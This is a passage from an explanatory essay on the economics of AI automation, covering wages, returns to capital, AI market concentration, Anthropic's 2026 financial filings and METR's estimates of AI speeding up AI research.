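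His claim is also only about wages. In *Life after work* (2025), Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil expect full automation to make most people much better off even if wages collapse, because people have other sources of income, such as investments.

### Competing with AI for land and energy

Low pay does the most harm when people need the same resources as AI. Suppose a plot of land can either grow food for one person or hold computers that earn $50,000 a year after costs. The owner won't rent it to a farmer for less than $50,000 a year. Someone who earns $20,000 a year cannot afford the food it would grow, even if they can find as much paid work as they want.

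Ricardo's example of trade between England and Portugal leaves out competition for resources, since Portugal doesn't buy English fields to house more Portuguese workers. AI companies and households would bid for the same land and electricity, and AI companies could buy more of both to run extra AI workers whenever those workers earned more than they cost.

Smith accepts this objection. He argues that comparative advantage protects a worker only if the resource that limits the stronger competitor isn't one the worker also needs. Compute meets this condition, but energy doesn't, since people need it too. If more energy were all it took to make more compute, he writes, it could make economic sense to starve people to run more AI. He compares this to the Colorado River, where agricultural businesses use most of the water and nearby households sometimes run short.

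Horses had a comparative advantage in pulling things, but that didn't protect them. Smith attributes this to city land and the time people spent looking after horses becoming more valuable in other uses, even though feed got cheaper. People still keep some horses for pleasure, and *On comparative advantage and AGI* suggests that people may similarly keep some jobs, such as entertainment and companionship, but not enough for everyone who wants one.

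Unlike horses, people can own property and vote. Smith expects most governments to limit or tax AI's use of resources before people starve. He republished his post in 2026 as a case for some restriction on data centres. He and Barnett both think pay could collapse if AI can expand freely into the land and energy people need, so they disagree less than their titles suggest. Smith thinks the difficulty of making chips, or else government limits, will probably prevent that.

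### Constant or falling returns

Barnett and Restrepo both assume that machines can do all work, but they reach different conclusions about pay because they assume different returns to scale. Restrepo's model has constant returns because compute and human skill are the only scarce inputs. This keeps the wage from falling as compute grows, and average pay ends up no lower than before AI. Barnett adds an input that cannot grow, so doubling labour and capital less than doubles output, and pay falls as the AI workforce expands.

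In a forum post on full automation, Trammell uses this distinction to test the common intuition that nobody will pay a decent wage for work a robot can do for the price of a kilowatt-hour of electricity. With constant returns, that kilowatt-hour would be expensive because it could produce a lot of other valuable things, so the worker need not lose anything. The intuition holds only if adding robots leaves each robot and each person with fewer natural resources to work with. Trammell thinks this effect is weak near current conditions because natural resources receive only a small share of income. It could be stronger in an economy hundreds of times larger, particularly if land is so hard to replace that its share of income grows.

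Trammell also shows how pay can collapse without any shortage of land. Suppose things can be produced either by machines alone or by people with tools. When machines working alone become more productive, investors move capital out of tools and into machines, leaving workers with less equipment. If labour and tools each receive half the income from the work they do together, pay halves every time the productivity of machines working alone doubles. Pay would hold steady in this example if the technology that makes workers more productive also doubled.

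### Korinek and Suh's scenarios

So far the argument has assumed that machines can do everything. In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, Korinek and Suh (2024) model how the economy might reach that point. They divide work into very small tasks and rank them by complexity, which they interpret as the amount of compute a machine needs to do each task. Machines can do the tasks below a complexity threshold that rises over time, and only people can do the rest. The tasks are complements, so plenty of one doesn't make up for a shortage of another.

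As long as many tasks still need people, labour is scarce, and automation can raise pay by making everything else cheaper. As those tasks run out, workers crowd into the few that remain. Eventually there are too few to employ everyone, so some workers have to take jobs machines can also do, and pay drops to the cost of having a machine do the same work.

In one of their examples, there is ten times as much capital as labour and neither grows. Pay rises almost sevenfold while machines take over the first 83% of tasks. It then falls by about 85%, and the fall ends when machines can do 91% of tasks, even though the other 9% still need people. Smith cites this model in support of his argument and describes the drop as a partial collapse that comes when machines take over the last task, but that timing is right only if investment keeps up with automation perfectly. In the model, the high pay before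 the drop comes from work machines cannot do, and comparative advantage becomes the main support for wages only afterwards.

Whether pay eventually collapses depends on whether human tasks have a maximum complexity. They might, because the brain's computing power is finite. In that case, machines reach the maximum in a finite time and pay collapses, however much people save and invest. If complexity has no upper limit, some tasks always remain for people, and the outcome becomes a race between automation and investment. With the values Korinek and Suh use in their simulations, their formula gives these results:

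| Share of remaining human-only tasks automated each year | Long-run growth in pay |
|---|---|
| 1% | 2% a year |
| 9% | 18% a year |
| 15% | 6% a year |
| More than 18% | None, after a collapse |

Up to 9%, faster automation is better for workers because it makes more use of abundant capital. Beyond that, investment cannot keep up.

Korinek and Suh simulate four scenarios. In "business as usual", machines take over 1% of the remaining tasks each year, and pay and output both grow by about 2%. In two others, tasks have a maximum complexity, so machines can eventually do all of them. If full automation takes 20 years, pay rises slightly and then collapses before automation is complete. If it takes five years, pay collapses after about three. In the fourth scenario, AI quickly automates a large block of tasks but leaves a long tail of tasks that it cannot do. Pay collapses at first, but around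 the ninth year enough capital has accumulated to make labour scarce again, and pay starts growing again. A collapse in pay would therefore not prove that human work had permanently lost its value.

Trammell argues that the level at which Korinek and Suh say pay would settle depends on an arbitrary choice about what to hold constant as machines become perfect substitutes for people, and that an equally reasonable choice could give a very different level. His objection doesn't affect the conclusion that pay would lose its scarcity premium, but the simulations are poor evidence of how low pay would go.

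Adding a fixed input worsens the outlook for pay, which supports Barnett's argument. When Korinek and Suh give minerals a 10% share of income in the business-as-usual scenario, pay peaks after about ten years and labour stops being scarce after 25, even though some tasks always need people. The return on capital falls as minerals run short, so investment stops while automation continues. This version has no technological progress apart from automation. In another extension, AI also automates research, and pay can rise explosively after an initial collapse. Korinek and Suh expect fixed inputs to slow that growth eventually, but they do not model fixed inputs and automated research together.

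### What would keep pay high

Pay could stay high if compute remained scarce relative to the work people want done. Smith's evidence for scarcity is Rock's law, the observation that the cost of a chip factory doubles every four years. Energy prices have changed little over time, so he infers that the main obstacles to making compute are specific to chips. Epoch AI estimated in October 2026 that the memory shipped with AI chips through 2027 could run 33 to 171 million AI agents at once using frontier models. If each agent worked around the clock at one person's pace, together they would do the work of roughly 140 to 720 million full-time workers, a small part of a world workforce of billions. But the same memory could run billions of agents using efficient open models, so compute is scarce only for work that needs the largest models. Better algorithms would make compute less scarce, unless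 demand for it grew just as fast.

Workers would have stronger protection if some tasks remained human-only, because the cost of AI does not limit pay for work that AI cannot do. These tasks are most likely to be physical. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) starts from the observation that seeing, moving and handling objects, which people find easy, can take far more computation than mathematics. If essential physical tasks need enough compute, people could keep doing them for a long time, and labour would keep a positive share of income. The protection would last indefinitely only if compute stopped growing or no amount of it could do the work. Korinek says in his lecture that purely cognitive work makes up only 10 to 20% of the economy, but he also expects automation of that work to attract heavy investment in automating the rest.

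A government could also reserve tasks for people by forbidding machines to do them. In Korinek and Suh's simulation, slowing automation in this way keeps pay growing exponentially. The economy gives up little output at first, but eventually it gives up almost all the output it could have had. Not every worker would benefit from the tasks that remain human. If people differ in the most complex task they can do, a shrinking group who can do the most complex work could earn more and more while everyone else's pay falls to what a machine earns.

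If neither condition holds, low pay could still be enough to live on if necessities became cheap. At $1.67 an hour, 2,000 hours of work a year brings in about $3,300. Someone who now spends $20,000 a year on necessities would need their cost to fall by five-sixths. AI could plausibly cut costs that much for manufactured goods, medical advice and other things whose cost is mostly labour. But competition from AI is most likely to push up the cost of rent and energy. If those take $8,000 of the $20,000, the wage wouldn't cover them even if everything else were free.

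## Whether capital can grow without limit

Restrepo's result for labour's share depends on compute growing without bound, but investors will buy new machines only while the returns justify the price. If returns fall too far, capital stops growing and workers can keep a sizeable share of income, even if machines can replace them fairly easily.

### How accumulation corrected itself

In *Capital in the Twenty-First Century* (2013), the economist Thomas Piketty argued that inequality tends to grow indefinitely because the rich save more than the poor and earn higher returns. Trammell and Patel think he was wrong about the past but will probably be right about the future. They argue that capital used to need workers to use it, so adding more lowered the return on all capital and raised wages.

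In the desert example, suppose that ten owners have ten wells each and that doubling the supply of water cuts its price to a quarter. If one owner digs ten more wells, the price falls by 17%, but that owner still earns 65% more. The other nine each lose 17% of their income, and the group's combined income falls by 9%. If all ten owners double their wells, their combined income halves, and the people who buy water benefit.

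Trammell and Patel offer several kinds of evidence that capital has become less valuable as it has become more plentiful. The capital share has been roughly constant for centuries, as we would expect if capital and labour need each other the way left shoes need right shoes, though it recently reached 44% in American business outside farming. Among countries using the latest technology, those with more capital per worker tend to have smaller capital shares. In studies of firms and industries, returns also fall quickly as capital accumulates. The review of 2,419 estimates from research between 1961 and 2017 supports the same conclusion.

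They add two arguments about technology. First, inventors mostly try to save labour. But if an economy had 100 workers and 1,000 robots that could each do a worker's job, inventors would concentrate on the robots, because a 1% improvement in the robots would be worth ten times as much as a 1% improvement in the workers. Second, if capital could already sustain growth by itself, each new technology could permanently raise the growth rate, whereas the richest economies have grown fairly steadily.

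This evidence is stronger for capital as a whole than for machines. The economics blog post *Building more will boost labor's share* (Marginal Revolution, 2025) quotes a study of 16 advanced countries over two centuries. The study found that buildings complement labour but machinery substitutes for it, and that labour's share of income has fallen since 1980 partly because machinery has grown relative to buildings. If so, investment in robots and chips adds to the kind of capital that substitutes for labour, and the self-correction may be weaker than the overall estimates imply.

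### Why a rising share might stop rising

Trammell and Patel argue that full automation would end the self-correction, because robots that don't need human labor stay useful as they multiply. The share of income going to robot owners would then rise to 100%. But they define full automation more narrowly than Restrepo does, requiring both that machines can produce every good or a close substitute and that capital is abundant. Albrecht questions the second condition.

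Albrecht finds it plausible that AI will raise the capital share a lot. But unless machines become perfect substitutes for people, the share can approach 100% only if capital grows forever. For that growth to continue, each additional machine must earn enough to cover its depreciation (the value it loses over the year) plus the return savers require for putting off spending, which Albrecht puts at 3–5%.

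With a required return of 4%, a machine that loses 10% of its value each year must earn 14% of its price annually, and one that loses 35% must earn 39%. If the return falls below the required level once the capital stock reaches some size, however large, people stop adding to it.

Albrecht describes three scenarios, which the constant-elasticity production function can put into numbers. Suppose capital is initially worth two years of output and receives 40% of income, so it earns 20% a year before depreciation. The hurdle is 14%. With σ = 2, the return R depends on k, the amount of capital per worker relative to today:

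$$R = 8\% + \frac{12\%}{\sqrt{k}}$$

The return starts at 20% and reaches 14% when capital has quadrupled. The outcomes in the three scenarios are:

| Scenario | Assumptions | Capital stops growing at | Final capital share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Historical | σ = 0.5 | 1.3 times today's level | 33% |
| Transition | σ = 2 | 4 times today's level | 57% |
| Zero-labour endpoint | σ = 2, and all production twice as efficient | Never | Approaches 100% |

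Albrecht says that Trammell and Patel go straight from easy substitution to the zero-labour endpoint and skip the transition scenario, where he thinks the capital share might settle at 50, 60 or 70%. He also thinks the economy would spend a long time in that scenario even if it were heading for the endpoint.

In the endpoint scenario, the return on capital has to stay above the hurdle however much capital accumulates. With σ above 1 and fixed technology, the return falls towards a floor as capital grows, so it is enough for the floor to be above the hurdle. The floor is 8% in the transition scenario and 16% in the endpoint scenario.

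Albrecht says that Séb Krier, who writes on AI policy, reached basically the same conclusion as he did, that Trammell and Patel are describing a knife-edge, meaning a result that holds only if some quantity has exactly the right value. Perfect substitution is a knife-edge because it requires σ to be infinite, but unlimited accumulation is not, since in this example it happens whenever production is more than 1.75 times as efficient as today. Krier also makes a broader criticism, in remarks the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Dos Capital*, that forecasts of the distant future rest on many assumptions and changing any one of them can change the forecast. That criticism is harder to answer, because Trammell and Patel's argument requires easy substitution, high returns and plentiful resources all at once.

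Fixed resources would eventually remove the floor under returns. Trammell and Patel estimate that natural resources receive about 5% of world income. If that share stayed constant, a millionfold increase in capital would halve the return, so a floor of 28% would drop to 14% and capital would stop growing. Albrecht would then be right that the capital stock is finite, but with σ = 2, labour's share would already be below 0.2%. Resources could seriously limit growth much sooner if their share rose, and Trammell and Patel expect it to rise eventually, perhaps to 100% once solar panels and robot factories fill the world.

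### Does obsolescence stop investment?

Albrecht also argues that fast technological progress works against accumulation, because the progress that makes machines better at replacing workers also makes last year's machines obsolete. He suggests that physical wear might take 5% of a machine's value each year and obsolescence another 20–30%. Trammell and Patel themselves cite an estimate that graphics chips lose 30% of their value a year, compared with an old rule of thumb of 5–10% for capital in general. In the example above, with a hurdle of 39%, production would have to become almost five times as efficient before capital could grow forever.

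Mowshowitz dismisses this line of argument, asking why anyone would discuss how easily capital substitutes for labour in a world where it has already replaced labour completely. But firms won't necessarily use a machine just because it can do a job. Suppose a $200,000 robot can do the work of someone who earns $50,000 a year. If the robot loses 10% of its value annually, it has to earn $28,000 a year to be worth buying, and firms will buy it. If it loses 35%, it has to earn $78,000, and the worker keeps the job.

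The worker doesn't keep it for long, however. If 30 points of the 35% loss come from cheaper new models, an equally capable robot will cost 30% less next year:

| Years from now | Price of an equally capable robot | What it must earn each year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $200,000 | $78,000 |
| 1 | $140,000 | $54,600 |
| 2 | $98,000 | $38,220 |
| 3 | $68,600 | $26,754 |

After two years, the robot is cheaper than the worker. After three, it is also cheaper than a robot that lost only 10% of its value a year and never improved. In this example, falling prices cause obsolescence, which delays the purchase, but they later make robots more competitive.

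Albrecht's hurdle also applies to the value of capital, which can stop growing while the work that capital does keeps increasing. An owner who spends $2 million a year on these robots buys 10 in the first year, 14 in the second, 20 in the third and 29 in the fourth. The value of the owner's stock levels off at about $5.7 million, because the old robots then lose as much value each year as the owner spends on new ones, but the work the stock can do still grows by about 43% a year.

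The effect on labour's share depends on σ. If the cost of using capital falls 30% a year relative to wages and σ = 2, firms use so much more capital that labour's share drops from 60% to about 4% in ten years. With σ = 0.5, it rises to about 90%. Rapid obsolescence speeds up the change but doesn't determine its direction. Few kinds of capital get cheaper this quickly, and a fall in the price of chips alone would have a much smaller effect.

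The history of computing shows that owners' income needn't grow with capacity. In his June 2026 podcast *Economics of AGI episode w Alex Imas and Phil Trammell*, Patel cites the economist Chad Jones's finding that the share of the economy spent on computing has been falling, even though the number of transistors has grown at least a trillionfold. Trammell puts Moore's law pessimistically, saying that the value of computation halves every 18 months. But Patel points out that an H100 chip cost more to rent in 2026 than it had three years earlier, although much better chips were available. He attributes this to smarter models, which make each hour of compute more valuable. The chip's rental price was far from falling 30% a year, but its rise might also reflect a temporary shortage of chips.

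Trammell adds that the number of machines can grow fast while returns stay low. If one robot can build 100 robots in a year, the interest rate measured in robots is enormous, but if the price of robots falls by 99% over the same year, the owner ends up no richer. Garett Jones takes this to an extreme in a thought experiment quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The wisdom of Garett Jones* (2026). Artificial workers become so abundant that capital is free and its owners earn nothing. Mowshowitz objects that if capital and labour are perfect substitutes, the wage would be zero too. He is right, because no firm would pay a person to do what a free machine can do.

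### Why returns might stay high

The desert example assumes that people soon run out of important uses for water. In *Is labor a luxury in the long run?*, Trammell (2026) contrasts water with oil, which people once used mainly in lamps. As oil became plentiful, they found uses for it in cars, jet engines and plastics, and its share of the economy grew as production rose a thousandfold. Trammell expects AI to be especially good at inventing new uses for capital, which would slow the fall in returns.

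Trammell and Patel also give a reason to doubt that the transition scenario could last. If the economy keeps growing and labour keeps a fixed share of income, wages must rise without limit and will eventually exceed the cost of any machine that can do the same work. If the worker's $50,000 wage grew 2% a year, it would pass $78,000 in about 23 years, and firms would buy the robot even if it had never become cheaper. This argument holds only if robot prices rise more slowly than wages, which is doubtful while making robots takes a lot of human labour.

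Investors might also accept lower returns than Albrecht assumes. Patel observes that the richest people leave most of their wealth invested, and cites Mark Zuckerberg, who could have Meta pay out its profits but prefers to let it build more data centres. In the same conversation, Trammell argues that people who never tire of accumulating will save the most and eventually own most of the wealth, so their preferences will matter most. Alex Imas, who directs work on the economics of AGI at Google DeepMind, replies that rich people will spend more if returns fall, and that people who want wealth purely for its own sake are unusual.

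More patient savers would make little difference to fast-depreciating equipment, though. If savers required a 1% return instead of 4%, machines that lose 10% of their value a year would have to earn 11% before depreciation instead of 14%. Machines that lose 35% a year would still have to earn 36%, down from 39%.

### When a few tasks still need people

All of this assumes that more capital can make up for a shortage of workers. It may not if some essential tasks still need people. As machines make everything else cheaper, those tasks take up a growing share of spending. This is the Baumol effect, and haircuts, nursing and teaching are familiar examples. Trammell and Patel accept that labour's share of income could rise if AI left people as the bottleneck for some important goods and services.

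Aghion, Jones and Jones built this idea into a model of economic growth, and Jones and Tonetti have developed it further. The tasks that hold back output, which they call weak links, can limit growth and keep labour's share high for a long time, even after machines have taken over most other work.

A simple version shows the mechanism. Suppose many equally important tasks go into output, and the elasticity of substitution between them is 0.5. Machines can do a fraction β of the tasks, and firms spread their capital K evenly over those. Workers, L, spread themselves over the rest. If one unit of capital can do as much as one worker, output is

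$$Y = \frac{1}{\dfrac{\beta^2}{K} + \dfrac{(1-\beta)^2}{L}}$$

However large the capital stock K becomes, output can't exceed L/(1−β)², where L is the amount of labour and β is the share of tasks that machines can do. If machines can do half the tasks and labour's share of income starts at 60%, even an infinite number of machines would raise output by only two-thirds.

Now suppose that capital again earns 20% at first, that the price of machines stays fixed and that investors keep buying until the return falls to 14%:

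| Tasks machines can do | Capital relative to today | Pay relative to today | Labour share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.3 times | 1.2 times | 67% |
| 90% | 36 times | 11 times | 40% |
| 99% | 3,300 times | 790 times | 34% |
| 100% | No limit | 0.7 times | Approaches zero |

Labour still gets about a third of income when machines can do 99% of tasks, because investors have built so many machines that the last 1% has become extremely valuable. Once machines can do that 1% too, workers are no longer scarce, and their pay falls to what a machine earns for the same work, about 30% less than workers earn today. A long period with a high labour share would therefore be poor evidence that the share will stay high.

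The figures in the table also apply only once the economy has had time to build all those machines. If AI learned to do 90% of tasks when capital had grown only tenfold, labour's share would drop to 16% before recovering to 40%. At 99%, capital would take about 44 years to reach 3,300 times today's level, even if it grew 20% a year. Labour's share could stay low for much of that time if automation came quickly. A lower hurdle would help workers here, since more machines make the remaining human tasks more valuable, but with σ = 2, more machines reduce labour's share.

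Weak links protect labour's share permanently only if some essential tasks can never be automated. Trammell lists the model by Aghion and colleagues among those where labour's share falls towards zero once automation is advanced enough. Restrepo reaches the same result because in his model computers eventually take over every bottleneck.

Where the human tasks are in the economy also matters. If making machines requires people, the shortage of labour slows the growth of capital, and capital takes longer to become cheap. If people are needed only for some of the things consumers buy, machines can build more machines without them. Trammell points out that labour's share could then be higher, because machine-made goods would become abundant while the human contribution stayed scarce. Standard growth models tend to exclude this possibility because they treat consumer goods and machines as one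 product with one price.

People are still heavily involved in making machines. In the podcast, Trammell says that capital receives only about 50% of the income from computers and electronics made in the United States, counting the whole supply chain, and that this share has been very stable. The rest goes to workers, so a rise in their wages makes the equipment that might replace them more expensive.

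## Whether AI companies would keep the profits

Even if most income goes to capital, the companies that develop AI might receive little of it. They have to pay for chips, data centres and electricity, and competition can force them to pass savings on to customers.

Suppose an AI system does a piece of legal work that a client would pay up to $1,000 for. The AI company charges $300, pays a data centre $200 for compute and spends $60 on everything else, so it makes $40 in profit on $300 of revenue. If investors would have funded the company for a return of $25, the other $15 is economic rent. The client gains $700, the difference between what the work was worth to them and what they paid.

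The data centre may earn a rent too. If it would have supplied the compute for $120, $80 of its $200 is rent, over five times the AI company's rent. If a rival offers the same work for $280, the AI company has to match the price or lose the client. If it matches, its profit halves to $20, less than its investors require, and the client gains another $20.

Competition like this makes it less likely that a few AI companies will end up owning almost everything, but labour's share of income can still fall. In Restrepo's model, markets are competitive and nearly all income still goes to the owners of compute.

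### The reinvestment loop

The claim that the process feeds itself rests on a loop with four links:

1. *Revenue buys compute.* The company needs money left over after its other costs, or investors willing to make up the difference, and suppliers need chips and power to sell.
2. *Compute improves models.* Markus' Academy's *AI Scaling Laws and Market Structure* (2025), a summary of a talk by Korinek, describes scaling laws, under which performance improves predictably with more computing power. Training data could run short, although synthetic data and better algorithms might make up for it.
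3. *Better models win revenue.* Customers have to value the improvement, and rivals must not offer something nearly as good for much less.
4. *Better models speed up AI research.* AI has to help with the steps that hold research back, and the results have to stay inside the company long enough to matter.

Suppose a company spends $10 billion on compute and the resulting model brings in $15 billion. Other costs take $3 billion, which leaves $12 billion for the next round, so the loop grows by 20%. If a rival forces the company to cut prices by 20% and sales volume stays the same, only $9 billion is left and the loop shrinks. It also shrinks if suppliers raise the price of compute by 30%, because $12 billion then buys only what $9.2 billion bought before.

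The loop can keep running for the industry even if no company keeps its lead. When customers switch from one developer to another, their money still pays for chips. One company would dominate permanently only if its loop ran faster than everyone else's.

### Why the market might concentrate

*Concentrating Intelligence* (Korinek and Vipra, 2024) examines the market for foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind chatbots and AI agents. Developers pay much of the cost of a model before they sell anything. If training costs $10 billion and each unit of use costs $1 to serve, a company that sells 2 billion units has to charge $6 per unit to break even, while one that sells 10 billion can charge $2. Korinek and Vipra find significant economies of scale of this kind. They also find economies of scope, which means it costs less for one company to serve several markets than for separate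 companies to serve one each.

These advantages could make the market tip, meaning that a small lead grows until one company has nearly all the customers. Data could have the same effect if more users supply more data, which improves the model and attracts more users. *The Economics of Digital Intelligence Capital* (2026) simulates a market with this feedback and tests how strong the feedback must be for a single company to replace several competitors. The simulation shows that tipping is possible, but whether the real market will tip depends on how much developers learn from their users, which outsiders can't easily measure.

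Korinek and Vipra also worry about vertical integration, where a developer combines with its suppliers or distributors. Economic Policy's *AI monopolies*, a summary of their study, mentions makers of chips, owners of data and providers of consumer products. A developer that controlled one of these could charge its rivals more or refuse to supply them. In *Is market power in AI inevitable?*, the economist Joshua Gans distinguishes three markets, for the data that trains a model, the data it needs to make a particular prediction, and the predictions themselves. A hospital group with exclusive patient records might have market power in both data markets even if many companies sold equally good models.

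Developers have since moved towards owning their infrastructure. Forlini (2026) reports in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* that Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, plans to set up its own data centres. Few new entrants could afford to spend on that scale.

Another part of the case, the low cost of serving one more customer, has become weaker. *Korinek & Vipra — Concentrating Intelligence*, a wiki summary of the paper, describes this cost as close to zero, which fits a chatbot answering short questions better than an agent that works for hours. According to MarketWatch's *Behind Anthropic's 1,127% revenue surge* (2026), most of Anthropic's revenue comes from customers who pay for the tokens (small pieces of data) that its models process, and every token takes compute. If serving a unit costs $5 instead of $1, the small company in the example has to charge $10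 and the large one $6, so the small company's price is 1.7 times the large one's instead of three times.

### Why a lead might not last

The same paper describes fierce competition among the leading developers. According to the wiki summary, the evidence includes a new entrant that reached the top in 17 months and prices close to those of Bertrand competition, in which rivals undercut each other until the price barely covers the cost of serving one more customer. Prices can't stay that low indefinitely when fixed costs are high. At $1 a unit, neither company in the first example recovers its $10 billion, so investors have to cover the losses or one of them has to leave the market, and the competition could eventually lead to a monopoly.

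So far, though, leads have been fragile. In June 2026, Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) put Anthropic ahead of OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns xAI, but warned that the lead might not last, particularly as Google planned to raise $80 billion for its own AI build-out. By October, Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026) judged that Anthropic had struggled in the third quarter relative to OpenAI and others, after a period of problems with the practical quality of its models.

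Developers also compete with open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. In late 2026 the best of these were some months behind the strongest closed models. Customers who don't need the newest capabilities can buy access to these models from any company with the chips to run them. Todd argues in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that this competition is likely to keep the price of AI below its value to customers.

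The lag before an equally good open model arrives determines how long a developer has to recover its training costs. If the lag is nine months, a model that cost $10 billion to train has to earn about $1.1 billion a month above its running costs. If the lag is three years, about $280 million a month is enough. Chip owners are less exposed to new models making their investment obsolete, because an old chip can run a new model.

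### What innovators have kept in the past

William Nordhaus, an economist at Yale, estimated that innovators in American businesses outside farming have captured only about 2.2% of the total benefit of their innovations since the Second World War. NBER's *Who Gains from Innovation?* explains that innovators start with about 7% of the benefit and lose that share over time.

A simple formula shows how the two effects combine. If an innovation's annual benefit to society stays constant for ever, the innovator's share of its total value is

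$$\text{share kept} = a \times \frac{r}{r+\lambda}$$

Here a is the initial share, λ is the rate at which it shrinks and r is the discount rate, which measures how much less a future dollar is worth than one today. With a discount rate of 9%, an initial share of 7% that shrinks at 20% a year comes to 2.2%. Other values give very different results:

| Initial share | Shrinks at 5% a year | Shrinks at 20% a year | Shrinks at 50% a year |
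|---|---|---|---|
| 7% | 4.5% | 2.2% | 1.1% |
| 30% | 19% | 9% | 5% |
| 90% | 58% | 28% | 14% |

AI companies might start with a larger share than most innovators. They can keep a model on their own servers, where rivals can't take it apart as they could a new machine, and few rivals can afford to train one as good. But their share might disappear faster. A developer that captured 30% of a model's benefit for nine months and nothing afterwards would keep only about 2% of the total benefit, close to the average Nordhaus found for innovators.

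Investors have overestimated this share before. Nordhaus considers a "new economy" that makes up 5% of output and whose productivity growth jumps from 5% to 15% a year after 1995. If its entrepreneurs captured 90% of the resulting benefit, the value of their companies would rise by $6 trillion, close to the actual rise between 1995 and 2000. On those assumptions, investors were expecting companies to capture about 40 times the historical share.

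AI companies could become enormous even if they captured only a small share of the benefits they created. If AI produced benefits worth $20 trillion a year, 2.2% would be $440 billion a year. The 2.2% estimate covers only Schumpeterian profits, which *Schumpeterian Profits and the Alchemist Fallacy* (Nordhaus, 2005) defines as the profits firms earn by appropriating the returns from innovation. It excludes the ordinary return on capital, so owners of data centres could take a growing share of national income even if AI developers captured no more than past innovators did.

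### What Anthropic's accounts show

In November 2026, Anthropic added third-quarter results to the filing for its stock market listing. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, gives these figures:

| | Second quarter of 2026 | Third quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $11.6 billion | $17.0 billion |
| Operating expenses | $10.6 billion | $17.5 billion |
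| Operating profit or loss | $974 million profit | $567 million loss |
| Adjusted operating margin | 19% | 15% |

In *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, Rijo (2026) quotes Anthropic's explanation for the loss. The company spent $5.0 billion on compute under short-term contracts, which cost significantly more than long-term ones, and took a $2.0 billion non-cash charge for matching donations. Without that charge, it would have made an operating profit of about $1.4 billion.

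The adjusted margin also excludes pay in company stock. It implies a profit of about $2.5 billion, up from $2.2 billion in the second quarter. Excluding stock pay makes the business look more profitable than it is for shareholders. It also obscures how the money is divided, because researchers with scarce skills can claim some of the rent as pay, which counts as labour income.

The accounts give some support to the loop's first link. Mowshowitz calculates that Anthropic had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion, so revenue had covered most of its spending. The third link is holding too, but competition is costing the company some revenue. Higher usage added about $6 billion to quarterly revenue, while price cuts and discounts reduced it by about $600 million. Customers gained more than that, because the figure excludes improvements in models whose price stayed the same.

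Anthropic's growth has slowed. Todd put its longer-term trend at roughly tenfold a year, but the 47% rise in the third quarter would amount to 4.6-fold growth if that rate continued for a year.

The company's commitments are much larger than what it has earned. Its purchases and leases come to about $895 billion, almost all for compute and infrastructure, and Rijo reports that they stretch over about two decades. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026) reports a further $150 billion to $175 billion in estimated compute payments. Spread evenly over 20 years, the $895 billion would be about $45 billion a year, compared with annual revenue of $68 billion at the third quarter's rate. But Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, points out that customers can leave at any time. If costs stayed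 fixed, a 15% fall in revenue would wipe out the adjusted profit.

### Which layer earns the rent

*Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) divides the supply chain into hardware such as chips, infrastructure such as data centres, and models. Much of what customers pay for models goes towards hardware and infrastructure. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic spent $8.9 billion on compute and infrastructure, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). That was 55% of its revenue.

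The high price of short-term compute suggests that suppliers are earning a scarcity rent. If short-term compute costs 50% more than long-term compute, Anthropic's suppliers received an extra $1.7 billion in the third quarter, more than the $1.4 billion Anthropic would have made without the donation charge.

Chip designers have had far higher margins than Anthropic. In the quarter that ended in October 2025, Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, made an operating profit of $36 billion on revenue of $57 billion, a margin of 63%. Those results are a year older than Anthropic's, and part of the margin is a return on earlier research. Even so, Nvidia's margin was four times Anthropic's adjusted margin, which suggests that chips have been a better source of rent than models.

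That could change. Google designs its own AI chips, and Anthropic has committed about $121 billion to Google's cloud. Google's chips give Anthropic an alternative to Nvidia, but using them means paying a company that sells rival models. Anthropic also expects its own infrastructure to replace short-term compute with cheaper long-term capacity. If that happens, suppliers will lose some of their rent, and Anthropic will keep the savings only if competition doesn't force it to cut prices.

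### Whether AI speeds up AI research

The last step in the loop, automating AI research, could matter most to whether a company gains a permanent lead. Mowshowitz concludes from the filing that this is Anthropic's core business plan, and that the company expects to lose to rivals if it fails to automate the research.

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, studied Anthropic's research for 11 weeks from August to October 2026. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. The main public evidence is an index that combines results from many tests. The index has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates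 Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports figures from 1.1 to 2.9, depending on the method, and 1.4 when METR includes other developers' models. METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI. Outsiders can't check that judgement because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

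*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) explains why doubling the pace of progress takes much more than doubling researchers' productivity. Progress comes from both better algorithms and more training compute. If each supplied half of earlier progress and compute keeps growing at the same rate, algorithms have to improve three times as fast for the total to double. Finding better algorithms takes both labour and compute for experiments. If the two are equally important and experimental compute doesn't increase, tripling the pace of algorithmic improvement takes nine times as much research labour. Cotra, who works at METR but not on this assessment, estimates a labour speed-up of around tenfold after allowing for uncertainty and for ideas getting harder to find. Anthropic staff informally report a speed-up of about twelvefold.

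AI can speed up coding much more than it speeds up research. In an extreme case from a forum discussion of an analysis by Kwa, half of researchers' time goes to work other than coding, and that work is a strict bottleneck. Even instant coding would at most double their output. On Cotra's assumptions, compute for experiments is also a bottleneck, so a company with twice its rival's compute and equally good AI researchers would improve its algorithms about 40% faster. Automating research would then make owning compute more important.

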